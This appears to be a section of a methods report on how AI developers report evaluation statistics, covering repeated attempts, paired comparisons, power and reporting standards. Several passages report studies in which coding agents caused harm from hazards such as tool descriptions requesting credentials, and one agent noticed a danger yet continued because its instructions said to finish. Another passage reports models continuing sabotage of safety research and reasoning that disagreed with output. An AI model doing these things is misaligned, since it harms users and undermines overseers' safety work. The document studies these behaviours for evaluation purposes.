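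Real models seem to be somewhere in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models, repeating every request five times at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across all 20 attempts, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Across the five attempts at a single temperature, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at a temperature of zero and 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. A few of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so I don't expect the exact rates to carry over to frontier models.

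### Three scores from the same attempts

Developers can summarise repeated attempts in at least three ways. The mean score, often written pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success at least once in $k$ attempts is pass@k, and success on all $k$ attempts is pass^k. If a model has succeeded on $c$ of its $K$ attempts at an item, the estimates for that item are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-c}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

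and the score for the test is the average over items. An item with five successes in six attempts has a mean score of 83%. Its score for at least one success in four is 100%, and its score for four out of four is 33%.

The table applies the three metrics to the two imaginary tests and to the two coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Test or agent | Mean score | At least once in five | All five |
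|---|---|---|---|
| Every item a coin toss | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Half always pass, half always fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If one developer reported 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview and another reported 49.1% for Devstral-2, and neither named the metric, DeepSWE-preview would appear to be ahead even though it is the much weaker agent.

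The cautious way to score repeated attempts depends on what counts as a success. For a dangerous capability or an attack, it is to report whether any attempt succeeded, because an attacker can try again. For safe conduct, it is to report whether every attempt succeeded, because an "at least once" measure would give full marks to a model that refused a harmful request in only one of ten attempts.

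In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a hazard, such as a tool description that asks for secret credentials. They tested 51 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Each combination tried every task four times, and programs checked whether the harm had occurred. Across all combinations, the agents caused harm in 46.0% of single attempts, and in at least one of four attempts on 55.0% of tasks.

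The study's headline attack success rate counts an attack as successful if any of four attempts succeeds. The abstract gives 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code without mentioning the four attempts, so someone who read only the abstract could easily mistake it for the single-attempt rate. The denominator is also unusual because it includes only tasks whose harmless versions the agent completed on all four attempts. This prevents an agent from looking safe because it can't do the tasks.

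Feng and colleagues also publish the counts behind these rates. Across 769 eligible pairs of a task and a harness, Opus 4.8 caused no harm in any of four attempts on 574 pairs, harm in some but not all attempts on 92, and harm in all four on 103. It caused harm in 19.1% of attempts, at least once in four attempts on 25.4% of pairs, and in all four on 13.4%. If every pair had carried the same 19.1% risk per attempt, the at-least-once rate would have been about 57%, so readers can't work out that rate from the per-attempt rate alone.

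The choice of metric can also change how two models compare. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max had nearly the same rate per attempt, at 59.9% and 59.0%, but over four attempts their rates were 67.4% and 73.8%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this ambiguity by reporting counts. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The Wilson interval of 31% to 83% applies only to further attempts on that network, and no number of those attempts can show how the model would do on a different one.

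### Consistency on easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models tried every task six times. The strictest score is the estimated chance that a model gets all four tasks in a family right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models by this measure averaged 85.8% on it, compared with 96% to 98% on a single attempt.

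GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers. Its errors were concentrated in a small number of tasks. If they had fallen at random, its strict score would have been only about 70% ($0.978^{16}$). Requiring four correct answers to the same task lowered its score only to 97.5%, so most of the drop came from adding the variants. Across the leading models, failure on one task only weakly predicted failure on its variants. A developer that reran a single wording many times would therefore have missed many of the failures.

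The strict score magnified small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt but by 29.4 points on the strict score. Part of that gap is due to refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from tasks they failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from tasks they failed only sometimes. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates don't represent easy tasks in general.

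### Token budgets and reasoning effort

More runs at one setting don't show what would happen at another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates random variation, which averaging reduces, from the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature and the scoring method. Those effects remain unless the tester varies the choices, and Messing recommends reporting how much the score depends on these choices.

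The token budget is the amount of text that a model may process and produce during an attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

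OpenAI cites a related result from AISI's cyber range, a simulated network that takes a model many steps to break into. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI doesn't give the performance at 10 million tokens, so readers can't convert the 59% into a number of steps or completed attacks.

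These gains matter most when a developer compares a score with a danger threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A confidence interval around the 5% would cover only the success rate at the smaller budget. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

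Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, has less predictable effects. Kelly and colleagues found that moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 63.1% to 80.5%, and moving from low to maximum effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35.3% to 67.6%. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points, and Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed. The effect also varied by type of task. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 on visual ones. Readers have no standard way to adjust a score obtained at a different effort level.

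### The software around the model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, or harness. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than two points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

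Much of the map-reduce effect may come from the format of the questions. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies had to answer it as an open-ended question. In a separate experiment on matched questions, Gringras found that switching between the two formats typically changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. The formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole measurement procedure rather than a change in the model.

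The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Developers can't assume that a scaffold that had little effect on one model will have little effect on another.

Feng and colleagues found an even larger gap for GLM-5.3, which caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, both on the any-of-four measure. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions in each harness. Codex instructs the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, and in some recorded attempts by another model, Kimi-K3, the agent identified the danger and then cited its instructions as a reason to continue. But the harnesses also differed in temperature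 and other settings, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the instructions.

### Crashes, time limits and missing items

The machines that run a test also add variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points between runs even at a temperature of zero. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of attempts failed because the program exceeded a time limit. The same program can pass on one submission and fail on another if the judging server is slower.

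Testers also have to decide how to handle an attempt that breaks down. Kelly and colleagues score an empty or failed response as wrong. Feng and colleagues rerun attempts that crash or time out. Zhou and colleagues removed one problem for every model after five requests to a single model returned nothing, and the removal changed no model's score by more than 0.72 points. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but rerunning an attempt gives an agent that got stuck another chance, and scoring it as wrong may penalize the model for a fault it didn't cause.

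Missing problems can affect a score more than repeated runs or sampling settings do. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, and a confidence interval based on the 477 would not account for why the other 23 were missing.

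### The settings a reader needs

To interpret a score from repeated attempts, a reader needs the number of attempts per item, the metric and its value of $k$, and the rule for handling broken attempts. For an agent, the report should also name the scaffold and its version, the tools, any active safeguards, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. If performance was still rising at the highest budget, the report should say so, because the score is then a lower bound on what the model can do.

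The name of a reasoning setting doesn't adequately describe how a model was tested. Kelly and colleagues ran both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon at "xhigh", but Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per response and Neon averaged 9,852. Developers count these tokens differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they still describe the test better than the setting's name does.

Temperature belongs in the report even when the tester could not control it, because it can change the average score as well as the spread. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and at zero. Some developers fix the temperature. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, did not accept a temperature setting when Zhou and colleagues tested it. The developer can then state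 that the temperature is fixed and give its value, which an outside tester may have no way to find out.

Reporting the temperature as "default" is also inadequate, because the default can differ between models. Four of the five harnesses in the study by Feng and colleagues sent no temperature with their requests, so the server used its default, which was 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

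## Comparing a model with its predecessor, a threshold or a human group

Many claims in a system card are comparisons. A developer writes that a model is safer than the last one, that it stays below a danger threshold, or that it helps novices little more than a search engine would. Such a claim rests on a difference or a ratio, which has its own uncertainty. The intervals around the separate scores don't reliably show how large that uncertainty is, even when both scores come from the same version of the test and the same settings.

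### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose that a new model handles 70 of 100 prompts safely and its predecessor handles 60. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

That comes to 6.7 points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point improvement runs from about −3 to +23 points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

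This unpaired formula is right if the two models answered different prompts. Developers usually give both models the same ones, and a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the prompts one at a time. Say that the new model succeeded on 14 prompts where its predecessor failed, and failed on 4 where its predecessor succeeded. With $b$ wins and $c$ losses on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

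$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 4.1 points here. The interval is now about +2 to +18, which excludes zero, although the totals are still 70 and 60. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends an adjusted version by Bonett and Price, which adds one to both the wins and the losses. It gives about +1 to +18.

A reader who has only the totals can't tell which interval applies. The same gap could come from 10 wins and no losses, with an interval of +4 to +16, or from 40 wins and 30 losses, with an interval of −6 to +26. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, notes that items both models get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which model is better. A test of 100 prompts may therefore contain only 18 informative ones.

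Wang offers a rule of thumb for this situation, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. For scores of 70% and 60%, this gives an interval for the difference of roughly +1 to +19 points. The rule comes from benchmarks of skills such as coding and mathematics, so it is only a guess for refusals or attacks. Wang also shows that on 164 coding problems, with scores near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with several answers averaged for each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

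Anthropic has the item-level results and sometimes uses them. For its June 2026 card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it took coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had several models continue from there. It reports that all the differences it describes are significant in paired tests. Elsewhere in the card, it relies on whether intervals overlap, for example when it says that Mythos 5 is similar to two earlier models on most measures of misaligned behaviour.

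Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ. If one model passes 600 of 1,000 items and another passes 650, their 95% intervals are 57% to 63% and 62% to 68%, which overlap. But the unpaired 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference, although a lack of overlap is good evidence that there is one.

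Readers can combine two printed margins in the same way as two standard errors. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic gave harmless-response rates of 98.43% (± 0.30%) for Claude Opus 4 and 98.96% (± 0.22%) for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4's rate is 0.53 percentage points lower. If the printed margins are half-widths of 95% intervals, the margin on that difference is 0.37 points, so the decline is probably real. Anthropic wrote that the models "performed similarly" but acknowledged that Opus 4 gave harmful responses slightly more often. Its harmful-response rate was 1.57%, about 50% higher than Sonnet 3.7's 1.04%. Readers can reasonably call the models similar if they consider a decline of this size too small to matter.

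### What "no significant change" leaves open

The value of a non-significant result depends on the test's statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent items that each model must answer is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

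where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. For a change of 5 points near 50%, this gives about 1,570 items per model. Pairing helps, and if the models disagree on 18% of the items, about 565 shared items are enough. Miller works through a paired example with a 3-point difference, arrives at 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. OpenAI's virology test for GPT-6 Astra has 322.

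By the same formula, a test would need about 2,100 separate prompts per model to have 80% power to detect the 0.011 drop in Astra's score on benign biology requests. With 300 prompts, an unpaired test would miss a real drop of this size more than 80% of the time.

A developer who finds no significant difference can add a sentence to the system card giving the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how different models interpret stored memories, reports that with 172 items it could detect an effect of about 0.033, three to four times the effect it observed. It concludes that a real effect too small to detect is at least as plausible as no effect.

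To show that nothing important has changed, a developer needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest decline it would accept. It should choose the margin before seeing the results, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it. For example, if the margin is 2 points and a safety score falls from 90% to 89%, the unpaired interval with 200 prompts per model is −7 to +5 points. The change isn't statistically significant, but a decline larger than the margin can't be ruled out. With 10,000 prompts per model, the interval is −1.8 to −0.2 points, so the decline is statistically significant but smaller than the margin.

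*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that claims of superiority and equivalence each need their own power calculation. Showing that two models scoring near 50% are within 5 percentage points of each other takes about 1,710 items per model if their true scores are identical, and about 3,400 if the new model's true score is 2 points lower.

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says the model was "best or statistically equivalent to the best model" on 15 measures of how well it follows Anthropic's written principles. The description of the test gives no equivalence margin, so "statistically equivalent" presumably means the differences weren't significant. Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations per model, but they cover only 40 topics, so the effective sample size is smaller.

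### Scores close to a threshold

Suppose that a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can pass at least 80% of the tasks in some category, and the model passes 38 of 50. Its score of 76% is below the threshold, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 86%, so the true pass rate could still be 80% or higher. The whole interval would be below 80% if the model passed 34 or fewer of the 50 tasks. With a score of 76%, the test would need about 385 tasks for the interval to exclude 80%.

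A result of 38 out of 50 doesn't show whether the model is above or below the 80% threshold. The decision therefore depends on whether the developer must show that the model is below the threshold or a regulator must show that it is above.

An evaluation can have two thresholds. For its 2025 virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the concern and a score above 80% as confirming it, and required further evaluation for scores in between. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks. Anthropic correctly described it as below the upper threshold, but both scores were also above the lower one, so these results alone weren't enough to rule out the concern.

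A threshold taken from human performance is also an estimate. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for the virology test was the experts' average score of 22.1%. A different group of experts would have produced a somewhat different average, so it would be hard to tell whether a model that scored 21% or 23% was below or above expert level. The formula for a difference should include the uncertainty in the human average, just as it would include the uncertainty in a second model's score.

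### Where "seven times more likely" comes from

Simula's figure of a sevenfold increase in compromised safety research comes from rates in an AISI summary that Anthropic printed in the Mythos 5 card. AISI gave each model the record of an AI agent that had already begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often the model continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

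The factor of seven therefore compares Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, and the factor for the Opus models is about 14. Since AISI rounded the rates to whole percentages, the factor of seven could be anywhere from 5.4 to 9.7 even before accounting for sampling error. Simula's wording also omits an important condition. When AISI let the models start the research themselves, Mythos 5 never compromised it.

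AISI calls the increase significant, but its summary gives no interval and no number of samples. To put an interval around a ratio $R$ of two failure rates, with $a$ failures in $n_A$ trials and $b$ failures in $n_B$, a reader can use the standard error of its logarithm:

$$SE(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

The ends of the 95% interval are $R$ divided and multiplied by $e^{1.96 \times SE}$.

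| New model | Old model | Interval for the sevenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.9 to 56 |
| 70 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 3.6 to 13.5 |
| 14 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1.6 to 30 |
| 140 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 4.4 to 11.1 |

The interval's width depends mostly on the smaller count. When the old model failed only once, one more failure would have halved the ratio, so the first interval is wide and includes 1 (no difference).

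Another figure in AISI's summary suggests that the samples were fairly large. Among the cases where Opus 4.7 continued the sabotage and its reasoning was recorded, the reasoning disagreed with the output 15% of the time. A rate that rounds to 15% requires at least 13 cases (two out of 13). Thirteen cases round to 1% of the total only if there were at least 867 samples. If AISI weighted all samples equally and used the same number for each model, the interval for the ratio between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is about 4 to 12.

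On those assumptions, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval is probably still too narrow, because samples that continue the same record aren't independent. AISI acknowledges that its scenarios cover a limited range and that models may never encounter such a record in real use.

### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with an AI model than without it. The participants are the independent units, and they are expensive, so the groups tend to be small.

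In the trial for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Claude Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

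The account of the trial doesn't define the plus-or-minus figures, and the interval for the uplift depends heavily on what they mean. The calculations below assume nine people per group.

| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation among participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| the half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
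| a standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4's result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That conclusion holds however the figures are read, because all three intervals include 2.8. Anthropic also concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't reach the threshold, but the trial supports that with 95% confidence only if the figures are standard deviations. The intervals are rough, since the bell-curve approximation is doubtful for groups this small. There is also only one control average, so an unusually weak control group would have inflated the uplift for both models.

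A much larger trial shows that recruiting more people doesn't guarantee a precise answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

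The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI more than doubling it, so the result does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which would have given 90% power with 75 people per group. The tasks proved so hard that there were only nine successes across both groups. Given the success rate in the control group, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

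After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues recovered some information by pooling results from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's limit of 2.8, because that limit applies to scores for a written plan and Hong and colleagues measured success in the laboratory.

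AI appears to help far more with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. An effect that large can be clear even in a small trial. But only ten people, all without a science background, did the multiple-choice and written tasks, each answering many questions. Asking more questions would give a more precise measure of their performance, but it would not show how other novices would do.

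### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons between identical models will be significant by chance, and system cards contain far more than 20 comparisons. In the automated behavioural audit for Mythos 5, Anthropic scored the model on more than 40 measures, from fraud to warmth, and plotted each with its own 95% interval beside three earlier models. If Mythos 5 were identical to all three, about six of the more than 120 comparisons would show a significant difference by chance. The audit can detect quite small differences because it had about 2,900 investigations per model, but with so many comparisons, a reader should be cautious about any single "slight regression" or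 slight improvement.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would have to reach the 0.25% level. This reduces power, so detecting a 5-point change near 50% would take almost 3,000 items per model instead of 1,570. Arawjo notes that the correction is needlessly strict when the comparisons share items, as they usually do in AI tests. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, instead proposes a 0.5% level for any new claim about cause and effect. Twenty independent tests at that level have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive.

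These corrections protect against false alarms, but a reviewer of safety results may worry more about missing a real decline. A developer could use a strict correction to dismiss a regression that deserves attention. Rerunning the test on new items is often better, because a real difference will usually appear again, unlike one due to chance.

A single trial can also include several comparisons. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes, first for everyone they had randomised and then for the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. On the cell-growing task, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference) was 0.059 in the full group and 0.025 among the regular attenders. A summary that mentioned only the second figure would suggest a clear effect. Hong and colleagues report both and registered their main outcome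 before the trial started, so readers can see that the significant result is one of several.

An uplift trial covering several kinds of weapon has the same problem on a larger scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon in which novices planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans on nine measures. The trial tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Nine measures, four domains and two kinds of help make 72 possible comparisons, even if the stages of a plan aren't graded separately. Gupta and colleagues argue for fixing the criteria in advance and for separating early warning signs from confirmed findings. They confirmed material uplift only in the radiological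 domain.

### The best run and the worst checkpoint

Developers test many versions of a model, known as snapshots or checkpoints, during training, and often run a test several times on each. Which result they choose to publish affects every comparison that follows.

If five snapshots each have a 50% chance of passing any given item on a 100-item test, a single run of one snapshot has a standard error of 5 points. The best of five runs will average about 56%, and the worst about 44%. Comparing the best run with the only run of an equally good predecessor would therefore show an improvement of about 6 points where none exists. Choosing the best run on a safety score, where higher is better, would hide a decline of that size.

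For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any snapshot, and generally published the final model's scores in the system card. But for one virology task, the card shows the highest scores from several snapshots. The caption labels these scores as a ceiling but doesn't include the number of snapshots. The highest scores are suitable for comparison with a danger threshold, but not with an earlier model unless the developer tested the same number of snapshots of both.

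For a test of creative biology, Anthropic preferred average scores to the best of 30 attempts at each question because someone misusing the model couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37. Their best-of-30 scores were 0.81 and 0.74. Anthropic published both sets of scores and the number of attempts, so a reviewer who disagrees can use the higher scores.

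## What standards, laws and developers' guidance ask reports to state

Only voluntary documents specify which statistics a system card should contain. The laws that bind developers use more general terms, such as results, validity and reproducibility. A regulator who asks for the number of test items can therefore usually cite published guidance recommending it, but rarely a binding rule.

### How STREAM awards credit

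STREAM comes closest to a checklist of the five disclosures, though no company has to follow it. Each criterion is worth one point for full credit and half a point for partial credit.

| Criterion | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.i, items | The number of unique items the model faced | If the developer used part of a test, also the size of the whole test and how it chose the part |
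| 3.iii, elicitation | How the developer prompted the model and sampled its answers, and any tools or scaffold | A detailed account, including the temperature and the limits on tokens or time |
| 4.i, results | A suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum | The figures in text, a table or a labelled chart, and the reason for choosing that summary |
| 4.ii, uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error | Also the number of runs, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a labelled chart |

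Criterion 4.ii gives a developer half a point for reporting an interval without the number of runs, but nothing for reporting the number of runs without an interval. The number of runs tends to matter more to an outside reader. On a simple right-or-wrong test, the reader can calculate a missing interval from the score and the number of items, but can seldom work out a missing number of runs.

Spread is the only one of the five that a report can omit and still get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues encourage but don't require a plot of the full distribution of results. They do require the information to appear in the model report itself, so an item count given only in the benchmark's original paper earns no credit.

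STREAM also lets evaluators choose the uncertainty measure, and one of its sample answers shows why readers need to know the method. In that answer, a fictional model has a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Elsewhere, STREAM gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the margin of error for ten runs is $1.96 \times 8.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 5.1 points, close to the example's 5.2. The interval would then describe only how the score varies when the same questions are repeated. STREAM's example of a well-reported item count has 48 questions, and on a test of that size the margin for new questions could be as large as 14 points.

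### Guidance from government institutes

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, and an international network of AI institutes was still citing it in July.

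The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft tells evaluators to document their settings and to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft treats the number of attempts per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty.

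The Princeton researchers object to that last point and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models with five runs per task, for more than 500 benchmark runs in all. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of reliability barely improved. NIST is right to consider cost when the aim is to estimate a score on new items, since repeats often improve that estimate only slightly. But only repeated runs can support a claim that a model behaves consistently.

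NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, is a published report on statistical methods, not a list of disclosures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as the report is titled (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the test's own questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on other, similar questions. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

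Keller and colleagues also tested a regression model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It makes more assumptions but gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also showed differences that aren't visible in an average. The AI models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get the same table question right or wrong on every attempt, but were less consistent on the arguments. Fitting such a regression requires the result for each question, so an outsider can't do it from a published average.

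NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they have assumed. One sentence in a system card would be enough to tell readers whether an interval like the one in STREAM's example applies to new questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which cited NIST's draft, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends standard errors or intervals, several attempts per item, and a record of the temperature and related settings. It also recommends reporting the reasoning effort alongside the results and, where possible, choosing the number of items with a power calculation.

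The network wrote this advice for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as trials with human participants. So it covers many of the dangerous-capability benchmarks in a system card, but not the attack success rates or the rates of misaligned behaviour.

The network recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best out of a model do so on one part of the test and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. This prevents an inflated score, but the result from a 100-item benchmark is then based on perhaps 25 items. At a score of 60%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 41% to 77%, compared with 50% to 69% for all 100 items. This makes it more important to report the item count, because a reader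 who looked up the benchmark's published size would assume the narrower interval.

Canada's guidance applies to developers as well as outside evaluators. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, along with the model version, temperature and prompts. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with an interval of 74% to 89%. The text doesn't name a formula, but the figures match a Wilson interval (the simpler normal approximation gives 76% to 90%). The guidance also treats overlapping intervals as a sign that scores of 83 and 87 may not differ. Overlap is a poor test in general, but the conclusion is correct here for two separate samples, because the interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 points. The guidance asks for a detailed description of the dataset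 but doesn't specifically mention the number of runs.

### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is the most detailed advice from a developer considered here, and it too addresses third parties. OpenAI wants these evaluators' reports to state the claim under test, the model and its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools and the safeguards. Reports should also give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how the evaluators looked for cheating, refusals and other distortions. OpenAI makes all of this subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

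The list of details doesn't include the number of items, a confidence interval or repeated runs to measure variation. It includes "attempts/retries", but only as part of the budget, meaning the number of chances the model gets. An evaluator could report everything on the list and still publish a success rate without saying that it came from 12 tasks.

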